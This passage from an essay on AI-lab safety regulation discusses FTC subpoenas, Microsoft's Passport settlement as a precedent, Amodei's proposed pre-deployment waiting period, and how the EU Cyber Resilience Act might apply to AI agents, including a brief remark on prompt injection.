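The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios later reported that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The agency can act against unfair or deceptive practices under existing law, so it could hold a lab to its public promises about safety.

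In August 2002, seven months after Gates's memo, Microsoft settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had made false security and privacy promises about Passport, its system for signing in to websites. The settlement required a security program and an independent assessment every two years. Microsoft's reform was therefore not entirely free of government pressure, although its security push had finished before the settlement.

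Passport also shows how little an outside assessment may achieve. It grew into the consumer identity system whose signing key hackers used in 2023. The Passport settlement was probably still in force when Microsoft stopped rotating the keys in 2021, since such settlements normally last 20 years. The assessors may never have been asked to check key rotation. If so, that is a warning to anyone now writing auditors' instructions for AI labs.

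Amodei opposes a general pause, but he wants Congress to go beyond audits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside labs. The government would be able to block risky training, and a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Established labs can afford compliance staff and outside tests more easily than a new competitor can, and a company near the front of a race has an interest in slowing everyone down. The objection is a good reason to check whom each rule would burden. It is weaker against the waiting period, which would mainly burden the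 companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

Amodei's proposal also suggests that he does not expect the market to make labs wait. If customers reliably rewarded labs for waiting, he would not need a law to make his competitors wait too. His view is evidence because he runs one of the labs in question, though he may have other motives for proposing the law.

### What European law requires of software vendors

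European law now requires many things that Microsoft chose to do. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, send a fuller notice within 72 hours of learning this, and submit a final report within 14 days of having a fix.

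The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess the security risks of each product and ship it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must also make its default settings secure, limit its attack surface, and normally provide security updates for at least five years. These requirements are close to the principles Microsoft taught in 2002. Companies that break the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

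Manufacturers of most products will check their own compliance. Operating systems, browsers and some other sensitive products face stricter rules, including an outside assessment if the manufacturer does not follow recognized standards. For those products, the Act can require a more independent review than the SDL did, since Microsoft reviewed its own software.

It is less clear how the Act will apply to agents. An agent sold as software would generally have to comply, but one that customers use only through a website might not have to. The rule against known exploitable vulnerabilities is also hard to apply to prompt injection, because every agent that reads strangers' text is vulnerable to it to some degree. Regulators could hardly ban all such agents, so they will probably look at whether the maker limited the damage, for instance by keeping the invoice agent's payment rule outside the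 model.

The Act applies when a company puts a product on the market. It would not have required a review before OpenAI ran its test in July, because the test was not a product.

### Doing what Microsoft's executives did

In 2002 Microsoft's executives decided in advance that security would take priority over deadlines, and they then paid for the resulting delay. Cherry noted at the time that this was the company's first security initiative to cover every product group, so no group could treat security as someone else's job. Pescatore told Computerworld that the executives also changed how the company evaluated its product managers and how it decided whether a product was ready to release.

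Outside evaluators can't make these decisions for a lab, although they can make it harder for executives to claim they didn't know about a problem. Lawsuits and fines can make bad decisions more expensive, but the same people still decide. Amodei's waiting period comes closest to what Microsoft's executives did because it would settle one conflict in advance and make competitors wait too. It is still only a proposal, and it covers one use of new models rather than the release of every agent.

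For now, the decision to delay a release rests with the labs' executives and boards. The White House standards due in January could strengthen the reviewers' position without new legislation. They could require each company to name someone who can halt a release or an internal test. Executives could still overrule that person, but the company would have to tell its auditor each time they did.
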